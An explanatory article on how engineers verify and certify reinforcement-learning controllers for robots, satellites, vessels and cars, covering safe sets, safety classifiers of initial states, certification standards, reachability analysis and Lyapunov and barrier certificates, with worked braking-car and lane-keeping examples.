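# Verifying reinforcement-learning controllers with learned safety classifiers

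## What is a reinforcement-learning controller, and when is its closed loop safe?

A reinforcement-learning controller is a rule for steering a physical system, such as a walking robot, a satellite or a car. A computer finds the rule by trial and error: engineers write a score for good behaviour, and a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and keeps adjusting the rule to raise the score. The rule is nearly always a neural network, and engineers can learn very little from its weights about whether the system will fall over or hit something.

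One way to check whether a closed loop is safe is to simulate the controller and the system together from many starting points, record which runs stay safe, and train a classifier to predict the outcome for all the starting points that were not simulated. *Case Studies in Data-Driven Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kozarev, Topcu and colleagues, 2016) sets out this method and tests it on adaptive control systems, nonlinear aircraft models and reinforcement-learning problems. The method gives a quantified confidence rather than a mathematical proof, but it can handle systems for which no one has equations in a convenient form.

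### Learning a policy

The standard account of reinforcement learning comes from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a loop. At each time step, the learner receives the state of its surroundings, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and responds with an action. One step later, it receives a new state and a number called the reward. Training aims to maximize the total reward over a whole run, so an action that lowers the reward now can still be right if it raises later rewards by more. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy.

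Control engineers call the learner the controller and its surroundings the plant. Here "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing. The plant includes even a robot's own motors, linkages and sensors, because the policy cannot change them at will.

Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of these parts in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*. They trained a policy for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide that moves around the International Space Station using electric fans. The state consists of the robot's distance from its goal position, its error in orientation, and its linear and angular velocity. The action is a force and a torque. The reward is higher when the robot reduces its error and lower when it moves fast. The team trained the policy in a simulator without gravity, varying the goal and the robot's mass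 distribution at random, and used it to control the real robot on the station on 27 May 2025. As far as the team knows, this was the first use of reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot in space.

Reinforcement-learning controllers also run humanoid robots. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a running policy in about 15 hours on 32,768 simulated robots at once, and a lightened version of their 1.8-metre humanoid then ran 100 metres in 14 seconds. In *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid with a depth camera walked for 40 minutes without a reset or a misstep on a 1.3 km outdoor route over stairs, rough ground and grassy slopes.

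Simulators are less useful for turbulent air because it is very hard to simulate faithfully. In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their policy in a wind tunnel, where it moved two flaps at the back of a simplified vehicle body. Within 300 runs of 40 seconds each, the policy learned to cut drag by 3.64%.

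In the humanoid projects, the engineers froze the network's weights before the robot left the simulator, so the robot ran exactly the function that training had produced. Frozen policies are the ones that matter for verification, because a check on a policy that is still learning would be out of date as soon as its weights changed.

### The closed loop, written out

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that shows why a policy can't be judged apart from the system it controls. They recorded the flap movements of a successful run and played them back from random initial conditions. The flaps moved as before but no longer responded to the pressures on the back of the body, and the drag reduction did not return. Engineers call this kind of playback open loop. In a closed loop, the policy reads the state, its action changes the state, and the changed state determines the next action.

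Some notation makes this exact. Write x(t) for the state at time step t and π for the policy, so that the action at that step is π(x(t)). Write f for the plant: a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The closed loop is then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

Applying the formula repeatedly from the initial condition x(0) produces the trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on, so x(0) determines the whole run. This requires the state to contain everything that affects the future. An unknown mass that stays constant throughout a run becomes an extra component of x(0). Any memory the controller uses is also part of the state, such as the last ten frames of sensor data that the sprinting policy of Huang and colleagues reads.

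Defining safety requires choosing an unsafe set U of states that must not occur and a time horizon T over which to check for them. An initial condition x(0) is safe if x(t) lies outside U for every t from 0 to T. The safe set is the set of all safe initial conditions.

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a 4.2 kg satellite to a commanded orientation, and first tested it in orbit on 30 October 2025. The unsafe set consists of states in which the satellite rotates faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, because fast rotation strains the antenna rods and makes communication and solar power less reliable. A separate onboard module switches the controller off if the satellite exceeds this limit. The first policy flown was trained with no limit on rotation. The team saw that it might exceed the limit when the commanded orientation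 was far from the current one, so they trained it further with a penalty on rates above 10 degrees per second.

That penalty is part of the reward, but it is not a safety requirement. Training raises the average total reward over many runs, so a large enough gain elsewhere can offset the penalty for a few seconds of fast rotation. Under the safety requirement, a single state in U makes the whole run unsafe, no matter how much reward it earns.

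### A car that always brakes

The running example is a car at distance d from an obstacle, moving towards it at speed v. The car can start at any distance from 0 to 100 m and any speed from 0 to 30 m/s, so the possible starting states form a rectangle. The policy always brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops. The unsafe set contains every state in which the car has reached the obstacle (d ≤ 0).

A car that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which is v²/10 here, so a start is safe exactly when d exceeds v²/10. At 10 m/s the car needs more than 10 metres, at 20 m/s more than 40, and at 30 m/s more than 90. The unsafe starts lie on or below the curve d = v²/10. For speeds from 0 to 30, the area under that curve is 900 and the area of the rectangle is 3,000, so unsafe starts make up 30% of the rectangle.

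The example is simple so that any method can be checked against a known answer. A real policy has no such formula. π is a network with perhaps hundreds of thousands of weights, f may be a physics engine, and the state may have dozens of components.

Even in this example, too short a horizon can make an unsafe start look safe. The fastest car stops after six seconds, so a six-second horizon covers every run to its end. With a two-second horizon, a car that starts 60 metres away at 30 m/s passes as safe because it still has 10 metres left, but it hits the obstacle about half a second later. As the horizon grows, the safe set shrinks or stays the same. Published tests of robots all have a limited horizon too. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a humanoid policy fell in 21 of 1,024 simulated runs of 30 seconds each. The other 1,003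 runs count as safe over 30 seconds, but the robot might have fallen later in some of them. Yu and colleagues counted a simulated run as a success after 20 seconds, so the failure rates of the two projects are not directly comparable.

The car also shows why safety has to be judged over whole runs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise checks, which test whether the policy picks a bad action in a given state, from multi-step checks, which test whether any trajectory of the closed loop reaches an unsafe state. Braking is never a bad action for a car heading for an obstacle, so a step-wise check would find no fault with this policy anywhere in the rectangle, even though almost a third of the starts end in a collision.

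### Which starts are safe?

Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, distinguish two problems in verifying such a policy. The first is to determine whether every trajectory from a given set of allowed starting states avoids the unsafe regions. The second is to find the subset of those starting states from which the policy is safe.

For the car, a single crash is enough to show that the answer to the first question is no, but that answer is not very useful. The answer to the second is the region where d exceeds v²/10, and a driver could use it by switching the policy on only inside that region. Gupta and Hwang's method computes the states that a closed loop can reach, and they likewise note that knowing the safe starts lets people use a policy that fails the first test, if they restrict where it begins.

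An overall failure rate can't replace the second answer, because failures can be concentrated in particular conditions. When Huang and colleagues gave their simulated sprinter sudden pushes, it recovered from every one at speeds of 1.0 and 5.5 m/s. At 6.5 m/s, with its joints close to their torque limits, it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones. Averaging over the three speeds would hide the fact that every failure happened at the highest speed, which an operator needs to know.

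### Safety and stability

Control theory has traditionally focused on stability, a property related to safety. A closed loop is stable at a goal state if trajectories that start near the goal stay near it and, in the stronger versions, converge to it. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) uses one of the stronger versions, local exponential stability. Let z(k) be the deviation from the goal after k steps. The goal is locally exponentially stable if there are constants c ≥ 1 and q < 1 such that every trajectory that starts close enough to the goal satisfies ‖z(k)‖ ≤ c·qᵏ·‖z(0)‖. The bound on the deviation then shrinks by a fixed factor at each step.

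The region of attraction is the set of all initial conditions from which the trajectory converges to the goal. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the largest region of a certain shape on which a chosen function of the state keeps falling until the system reaches the goal. Every trajectory that starts in that region converges, but trajectories that start outside it may converge too, so the region is a cautious estimate of the full set.

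Neither safety nor convergence implies the other. If the equations of motion let the car pass through the obstacle, it comes to rest from every start in the rectangle, yet 30% of those starts are unsafe. A humanoid that wanders around a room for a minute without falling is safe over that horizon but never converges to anything. The two properties are therefore proved differently. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) describes barrier functions, which establish safety by showing that trajectories never leave a given set, whether or not they settle inside it.

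Training does not by default ensure that the system stays at the goal or returns there after a small deviation. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* points out that a policy trained for reward may push the system away from the goal even when it is already there, because the policy's output at the goal need not be zero. Subtracting that output from every action fixes this, but a separate numerical test must then confirm that small deviations die out.

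Many practical requirements mix the two. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a study of a pendulum on a cart, where success means stabilising the pendulum before the cart runs out of track. The study sampled 80,979 four-dimensional initial conditions, and each simulation lasted 40 seconds. It compared two policies, one trained on a detailed model of the laboratory equipment and the other on a simplified linear model. When both were tested on the detailed model, the first succeeded from a much larger region of initial conditions. Because the plant was the same in both tests, the difference came from the policies.

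### The classifier and its two errors

A safe set and a region of attraction each split the possible starting states into two groups, and Kozarev and colleagues built on this. A binary classifier is a function that assigns one of two labels to an input, and a computer can fit one to examples whose labels are already known. For the car, the input is the pair (d, v) and the labels are "safe" and "unsafe". A classifier trained to assign these labels is a safety classifier.

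The classifier can make two kinds of error. In a false-safe error, it labels an unsafe start safe, which can lead to a car hitting an obstacle. In a false-unsafe error, it labels a safe start unsafe, which rules out a start the policy could have handled safely but causes no damage.

Suppose the classifier for the car can only draw a straight line through the rectangle, although the true boundary is a curve. One candidate labels a start safe when d is greater than 3v. This line never falls below the curve, so there are no false-safe errors, but the classifier labels safe starts covering 15% of the rectangle as unsafe. Another candidate labels a start safe when d is greater than 1.5v. It is wrong on only about 11% of the rectangle, so anyone who compared the two by accuracy alone would choose it. But its false-safe errors cover about 9% of the rectangle, so it labels almost a third of all the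 starts that end in a collision as safe.

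## Why are learned controllers hard to certify?

In certification, an independent body confirms in writing that a product, or the process that made it, meets specified requirements. For software in vehicles, engineers break down requirements on the whole vehicle into requirements on each system and program, then write code to meet them. They also keep a record, called traceability, that links every piece of code to the requirement it serves and the tests that exercise it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviews the main standards, including DO-178C for airborne software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Both require more rigour where a failure could do more harm.

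*Reinforcement Learning-Based Tracking Control of USVs in Varying Operational Conditions* (Martinsen, Lekkas and colleagues, 2020) draws on experience with marine control systems to describe two kinds of evidence that certifiers rely on. Primary evidence comes from product verification, which examines the finished system directly, and circumstantial evidence comes from process verification, which examines how the developers built it.

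A hand-written emergency brake for the car in the running example would pass through this procedure easily. The car must stop before it reaches the obstacle, so the program compares the distance d with v²/10 plus a margin and brakes as soon as d is no larger than that sum. A reviewer can trace the 10 to the braking rate of 5 m/s², and a tester can try distances on either side of the threshold. If a trained network decides when to brake instead, most of these steps are no longer possible.

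### A reward instead of a requirement

Gains elsewhere in the score can outweigh any penalty, as with the satellite's penalty for fast rotation. Suppose a car loses one point for each second of travel and 1,000 points for a crash. A careful policy takes 60 seconds, never crashes, and loses 60 points per run. A faster policy takes 57 seconds and crashes once in 1,000 runs, so it loses 58 points on average, and training favours it. A larger penalty makes crashes rarer but doesn't rule them out. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the faster policy is worse than the careful one, but a policy that takes 57 seconds and crashes once in 10,000 runs would again lose only 58 points on average.

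A score can also leave out things that its designers want. Martinsen and colleagues trained a controller for *ReVolt*, a three-metre, 257 kg model of an uncrewed ship, to follow a planned path. Their score penalised the square of the tracking error. Control theory guarantees that the best policy for such a penalty brings the error to zero, so a policy could not score well while leaving the vessel off course. But the penalty did not specify how the vessel should return to the path. The team wanted it to turn its bow towards the path when it was far away, because the hull moves most efficiently forwards, so they had to add a term linking heading error to position error. They describe this tuning as far from trivial, and consider it quite difficult to guarantee that the best policy for a given score has no unwanted side effects.

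### No design to trace

Even if the reward expressed the requirement perfectly, a certifier would still want to know which part of the controller meets it. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is a gap analysis of why existing aviation standards cannot be relied on for AI. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, write many of the technical standards for aircraft. Slides from their joint committee on AI, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarise the problem. Conventional certification assumes that people design software for other people to read and audit, and that the source code traces back to functional requirements. In machine learning, the training program produces the low-level design, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a functional requirement.

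Test coverage also loses its meaning for learned controllers, because their behavior depends on weights that coverage doesn't measure. Under DO-178C, testers of the most critical software must exercise every condition that contributes to a decision in the code. A typical policy network runs as a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. The loop's only decision is whether a number is negative, so a few inputs cover it completely. The same inputs would fully cover a network with different weights, even if those weights made it drive a car into an obstacle.

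### Checking a single decision

An engineer might check only the network's outputs instead of trying to interpret the network. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that steers by laser scanner. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the robot must never choose "forward", even if noise shifts each reading slightly. The possible noisy readings form a box in the input space, and the engineer checks whether any point in the box makes the network choose "forward". This check considers one step at a time, so it does not involve the plant.

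The box contains too many points to check one by one. Most policy networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can quickly answer the question for that case. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ such cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for a small network of 300 units.

Good algorithms rule out most cases without checking each one. But the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Marzari and colleagues credit this result to the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex.

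The hardness arises because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Take m clauses such as "A or B or not C", and ask whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies all of them. This is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem. A network can represent it as follows:

- Each letter becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. "Not C" has the value 1 − C.
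- A clause whose three parts have the values a, b and c becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails.
- For each input, the network subtracts x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between.

The output is the sum of these terms. It reaches m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. So if an algorithm could quickly determine, for any ReLU network, whether the output can reach a given value, it could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

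Finding every input that leads to an unsafe action is even harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues classify this problem as #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

These results concern the worst case. Trained policies do not usually encode logic puzzles, and existing tools can answer many questions about single decisions. Analyzing a whole run is harder because it contains many decisions. A policy with 300 units that acts 50 times a second for 20 seconds uses its network 1,000 times, so an exact analysis of the run must account for 300,000 units and the plant's response after each action.

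### Feedback

Marzari and colleagues warn that errors compound, so a policy can violate safety over a long run even if noise barely changes its action at any single step. Showing robustness at each step therefore does not remove the need for the long analysis.

A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that noise in the sensors shifts the system by at most 1 mm per step, and that the closed loop multiplies any existing deviation by a factor g. The deviation e, in millimetres, then satisfies

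e(t+1) ≤ g·e(t) + 1, with e(0) = 0.

Suppose noise adds up to 1 mm of deviation at each step, and the deviation already present is multiplied by a factor g. If g is 0.95, the total deviation never exceeds 20 mm, but if g is 1.05, it can reach 2.6 metres after 100 steps. Checking the policy's sensitivity to noise at each step cannot distinguish these cases, because the policy is equally insensitive in both and g depends on the plant as well as the policy.

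Because of feedback, the policy also helps determine which states it encounters. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a walking robot that places a foot badly starts its next step from an unusual posture, where its network may have had little training and may do worse. Retraining the policy to prevent a particular fall also changes how the robot moves before and after that point, so test states that engineers recorded with the old policy may no longer be the ones that matter.

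Reinforcement learning makes it hard to supply a kind of evidence that regulators expect. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that developers selected and labelled their data properly and that the data represent the conditions of use. In reinforcement learning, nobody selects or labels the training states. Successive versions of the policy generate them by acting, and the final version may visit different states.

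Certification is also hard because engineers know the plant only through a model. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume that the model is known or accurately approximated. *ReVolt* performed somewhat worse at sea than in its simulator, and Martinsen and colleagues suggest several likely causes. Velocity estimates were noisy, especially at low speed. The thrusters took time to turn and spin up, but the control algorithm assumed that they produced the desired thrust at once. The vessel also had a recently fitted vertical stabiliser between its rear thrusters, which the software that divides work among the thrusters did not account for. A proof based on the algorithm's model of the vessel would not have accounted for any of these problems.

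### What evidence is left?

The *ReVolt* study discusses assurance from the perspective of a classification society, the kind of organisation that certifies ships. It describes two ways to produce evidence about a learned controller. One is to test it in many representative scenarios, mostly in simulation, with a smaller number of real trials to check that the simulator is accurate. Developers often need a simulator for training, and reusing it for testing saves work, but a flaw in the simulator can then distort both the training and the test results. Nobody has settled how to choose representative scenarios either.

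The other way is to use control theory and knowledge of the physical system to restrict what the algorithm can learn, so that unwanted behaviour cannot arise. The difficulty is finding restrictions that guarantee safety and still leave a useful controller.

In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that applied mathematical verification to machine learning. They conclude that comprehensive guarantees are hard to get from testing alone, and that the mathematical methods are hard to apply to large models and have had little real-world validation.

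Evidence about the development process could fill part of the gap. According to EASA, one cannot separate a learned model's behaviour from its data and learning process, which is a reason to examine both closely. Martinsen and colleagues likewise want any future framework to cover both the controller and how developers build it. However, a sound process is weaker evidence for a learned controller than for conventional software. Careful reviewers can find a wrong threshold in hand-written code, but a careful training run can still produce a policy that fails from some part of the state space.

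### Regulators and standards in late 2026

A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing the first aviation standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first issue of the standard from SAE International and EUROCAE will cover only models that engineers train offline on labelled examples and that do not change in use, which excludes reinforcement learning. It will also cover functions only up to assurance level C. Aviation grades functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety, so the most critical flight controls are excluded however they are trained. The committee plans to add reinforcement learning in a second issue. Before that,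 it intends to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, which EUROCAE schedules for 30 June 2027.

EASA has gone a little further, though only in draft. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA intends to extend it to reinforcement learning later. The public comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

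In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper on AI, a separate guidance document, for consultation until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The paper is meant to prepare for later rules, so it does not give manufacturers settled criteria to meet.

The US Federal Aviation Administration proposed Overarching Properties as an alternative to DO-178C. According to Tambon and colleagues, it sets three conditions. The specified behaviour must match what people want, the implementation must be correct under foreseeable conditions, and any part of the implementation that the specified behaviour does not need must have no unacceptable effect on safety. The last condition is hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody can identify the parts that the behaviour does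 not need. Tambon and colleagues found that the approach lacked a clear checklist and that industry had not adopted it widely by 2021.

The same review found that the main road-vehicle standards did not deal properly with machine learning either. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. A companion standard, ISO/PAS 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a crash caused by a policy running exactly as trained. But in 2021 it offered no strict criteria for typical weaknesses of learned models, such as errors on unfamiliar inputs. In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles.

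### What learning adds and what it inherits

Many of these difficulties are older than deep reinforcement learning. The *ReVolt* controller is a useful case because it learns by reinforcement but contains no deep network and is built much like a classical adaptive controller, which keeps adjusting its parameters in use. Its model of the vessel has 19 unknown parameters, which represent quantities such as hull drag and the force of wind and current. Engineers can compare these quantities with measurements, unlike the weights of a deep network.

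Martinsen and colleagues call the verification of their adaptive vessel controller an open problem because its parameters change while it runs. Every combination of parameters that the controller may adopt has to be safe, so the parameters become part of the closed-loop state. The vessel's position, heading and velocities make up six numbers, and the 19 parameter estimates bring the total to 25, not counting the policy's adjustable weights. A frozen policy is easier to check in this respect because its parameters stay fixed. Martinsen and colleagues suggest letting the controller use new parameters only after a simulation has verified them, or keeping it within a set already known to be safe, which amounts to freezing it.

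Nonlinear systems are hard to verify even when nothing in them learns or adapts. Mathematicians showed in the 1990s that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a trajectory ever reaches a given set, even for systems with two state variables and a piecewise linear rule. Limiting the check to a finite horizon removes this obstacle, but the calculation can still be very large.

Compounding errors and imperfect plant models affect every kind of feedback control. Engineers have long designed controllers by minimising a cost function, so a controller that scores well but misses its requirements is not a new problem either. But the classical methods produce a formula for the controller, which engineers can then analyse.

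Learned controllers are hard to certify mainly because they lack a simple formula for the control law. Hand-written code with many branches can also be NP-hard to check, but a programmer can keep the branches few and add each one to meet a requirement. Training produces hundreds or thousands of branches, one for each ReLU unit, and places them wherever they raise the reward. This procedure does not determine what the network will do far from the states seen in training. Engineers can test the controller without analyzing the network by running the closed loop and recording the outcome, but the result still depends on the model of the plant and on which initial conditions they try.

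## How much can be proved about a learned controller's behaviour?

A proof covers every initial condition in a region, which sampling alone can't do because there are infinitely many. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer a simulated car past two obstacles and saw no failures in 1,000 sampled runs. An analysis of the whole starting region nevertheless found that the car might enter the unsafe set after three steps. The samples could have missed a rare failure, or the warning could have come from an approximation error in the analysis. After changing the policy's action in 39 small cells of the state space, the team proved that no start in the region led to a collision.

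### Pushing boxes forward

Forward reachability analysis is like a simulation that tracks a set of states instead of a single state. R(0) is the set of allowed starting states, and R(t+1) is the set of all states that the closed loop can enter one step after a state in R(t). If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set U up to the horizon, every allowed start is safe over that horizon.

For a policy network, computing these sets exactly is usually intractable. Most methods, including the one in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021), therefore compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain the true ones. The check remains sound because if the larger set avoids U, so does the true set. An overlap with U does not prove that the system can reach U, because the system may be unable to enter the overlapping states.

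The simplest larger set is a box, which gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. The analysis then runs as follows:

1. Work through the network layer by layer, computing limits on each unit's output from the limits on its inputs. The last layer gives limits on the action.
2. Apply the plant's equations to the box of states and the range of actions, and draw a new box around every possible result.
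3. Check whether the new box overlaps U. If it does not, return to the first step with the new box.

A plant also moves between control steps, so a careful analysis encloses the states in between as well.

Boxes tend to grow, and a car that keeps to its lane shows why. The car's offset from the centre of the lane is x metres. It starts between −1 and 1, and the unsafe set is any offset beyond 2 metres on either side. At each step the policy moves the car sideways by u metres, so x(t+1) = x(t) + u. The policy is a network with two ReLU units:

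u = 0.5·max(0, −x) − 0.5·max(0, x).

This is another way to write u = −0.5x. The policy halves the offset at every step, and the car never comes near the edge of the lane.

The box calculation greatly overestimates the offset. For x between −1 and 1, each ReLU unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This range is exact, but adding it to the range of x gives a box from −1.5 to 1.5, and the next step gives −2.25 to 2.25, which overlaps the unsafe set. After ten steps the box extends 58 metres on either side, while the true offset is at most a millimetre.

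The box loses the connection between state and action. It combines a car at x = 1 with a push of +0.5, although the policy pushes that way only when the car is on the other side. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for likewise assuming that the controller could produce its most extreme outputs at every state.

Splitting the starting set makes it possible to prove more steps, because the action varies less within a small piece. With four equal pieces, each followed separately, the boxes stay inside the lane for five steps instead of one. Proving ten steps takes 29 pieces, and proving twenty takes 1,663. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable needs 29 pieces, a system with four variables needs about 700,000 boxes and one with twelve needs more than 10¹⁷.

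### Keeping state and action together

Better methods keep track of how the action depends on the state. Everett and colleagues bound the network above and below by linear functions of the state. For the lane-keeping policy, the tightest upper and lower bounds are both −0.5x, which would give the true reachable set without any splitting. Real networks are nonlinear, so a gap remains between the two bounds, and it narrows as the box shrinks. Combining these bounds with splitting made the estimated sets five times less conservative than those of the best earlier method, in a 150th of the computing time. The team also applied the method to a system with 270 state variables, so having many variables does not by itself rule out a proof. However, the basic version assumes that the plant is linear, which makes the plant's half of each step easy.

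*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses star sets, which describe states and actions with the same variables and linear constraints on those variables. Each action therefore stays linked to the states that produce it. When the input to a ReLU unit can have either sign, the program splits the set in two so that the unit is linear on each part. The result is exact for a linear plant, but the number of sets can grow at every step.

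One test case was an emergency brake for a car. The policy, trained in a driving simulator with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a reinforcement-learning method for continuous actions, has hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. The plant is a linear model of distance and speed, plus a second network that converts braking force into deceleration. For starting distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 m/s, the bounds from intervals and from an older polyhedron method became useless after two steps. The exact star method took 831 seconds to cover 50 steps. Replacing the collection of stars with a single box after each step reduced the time to 104 seconds and lost almost no precision.

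To find the safe starts, the team then raised the top speed for each ten-metre band of distance until the proof failed. The proof had to show that, at every step, the time left before a collision exceeded the time that full braking would take. The highest speeds they could certify were 4 m/s at 10 to 20 metres, 10 m/s at 40 to 50 metres, and 26 m/s at 90 to 100 metres.

By the team's formula, a car braking fully from 30 m/s stops in 36 metres, so the brakes allow a much higher speed than the 10 m/s certified at 40 to 50 metres. The policy may brake too gently at those distances, since it was trained only at 25 to 28 m/s from about 100 metres. The strict requirement and the remaining looseness in the bounds may also contribute, and the results don't separate these causes. The horizon is also short, at fifty steps or 3.3 seconds, while the car in the team's sample run took 8.5 seconds to stop.

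A second test, on adaptive cruise control with six state variables, shows that a failed proof is hard to interpret. The team divided the lead car's range of starting positions into ten slices. A controller with 100 units passed in every slice, and each check took about five minutes. A controller with 200 units got the verdict "uncertain" in five of the ten. Random simulations of those five slices found no violations, so the larger controller may be safe there, but the analysis cannot determine whether it is.

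### Working backward from the crash

Tran and colleagues had to run a new forward analysis for every speed they tried. Backward reachability instead starts from the unsafe set and finds all the states from which the closed loop enters that set within the horizon. These states form the backward reachable tube, and the allowed initial states outside the tube form the safe set.

Gupta and Hwang compute the tube by tracking a function of the state instead of a shape. They choose a function l(x) that is zero or negative exactly on the unsafe set. For the braking car of the running example, l can be the distance d. Let M(x) be the smallest value of l along the trajectory from x. If M(x) is zero or negative, the trajectory enters the unsafe set, so x belongs to the tube. The braking car is closest to the obstacle when it stops, so M = d − v²/10, and setting M to zero gives the known boundary.

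Most systems have no such formula, so Gupta and Hwang solve a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation from optimal control, backward in time:

∂M/∂t + min{0, min over e of ∇M·(g(x, π(x)) + e)} = 0, with M(x, 0) = l(x).

Here g is the rate at which the state changes in the plant model, and e is the model's error. The product with ∇M is the rate at which M changes as the system moves. The inner minimum corresponds to the most harmful error within the stated bounds. Because of the outer minimum, M never rises as the calculation goes back in time, so once a state is in the tube, it remains there. This matters for trajectories that enter the unsafe set and then leave it.

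Allowing for model error shrinks the set of states that can be certified safe. If the car's brakes might deliver as little as 4 m/s² instead of 5, the worst-case stopping distance becomes v²/8, and the certified share of the rectangle falls from 70% to 63%. Gupta and Hwang learn the plant model from data and estimate the error bounds from the model's errors on held-out data. The proof therefore depends on a statistical estimate, and an error larger than the estimated bound anywhere in the state space would invalidate it.

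They tested the method on a simulated ground robot and a simulated drone, with policies trained to avoid two obstacles. In both cases the forward analysis found an overlap with an obstacle. The backward tube of one obstacle missed the starting region, while the other obstacle's tube covered part of it. Comparison with sampled trajectories showed that the computed safe set was somewhat too small, a harmless error because it excludes some safe states but does not admit unsafe ones.

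Networks are difficult to run in reverse because many inputs can produce the same output. Gupta and Hwang avoid the problem by evaluating the policy forward at each point of a grid. But with 100 grid points per variable, a grid over two variables has 10,000 points and a grid over six has a trillion. The software they used had handled problems with up to ten dimensions, which they consider enough for most physical systems, though a humanoid robot has far more.

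In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) replace the equation with a graph. They describe a taxiing aircraft's state by its distance from the centre line and its heading error, and divide the state space into cells. Arrows lead from each cell to every cell the aircraft might enter one time step later. They follow the arrows backward from the unsafe cells to find every starting cell from which the aircraft might reach one. Because the graph is finite, the search needs no time limit.

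Similar methods can handle random faults. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) considers motors that sometimes ignore a command or carry it out twice. The method groups states into boxes and computes, for each box of starting states, an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. A starting state counts as safe if its bound is below a chosen threshold. Bacci and Parker apply the method to policies that balance a pole on a cart and swing a pendulum, again with a known model of the physics.

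### Certificates

A certificate is a function of the state whose properties only need to be checked over one step. If they hold, a conclusion follows for all later steps.

A Lyapunov function proves convergence. Put the goal state at 0. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function for the closed loop on a region if

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in the region;
- V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x in the region except 0.

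V behaves like energy that the system keeps losing. If the region is bounded and consists of all states where V is at most some constant c, no trajectory can leave it. If the closed loop is also continuous, every trajectory that starts in the region converges to the goal. For the lane-keeping policy, V = x² works because its value after one step is 0.25x². This proves convergence from every starting state, with no limit on the number of steps, although the boxes failed after two.

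A barrier certificate proves safety. It is a function B such that

- B(x) < 0 for every allowed start;
- B(x) ≥ 0 for every unsafe state;
- whenever B(x) < 0, B(f(x, π(x))) < 0 as well.

A trajectory that starts where B is negative stays there, so it never becomes unsafe. For the braking car, B = v²/10 − d works. While the car brakes, its stopping distance v²/10 and the remaining distance d shrink by the same amount, so B stays constant. This certificate covers every safe starting state, but finding it required the formula for the stopping distance.

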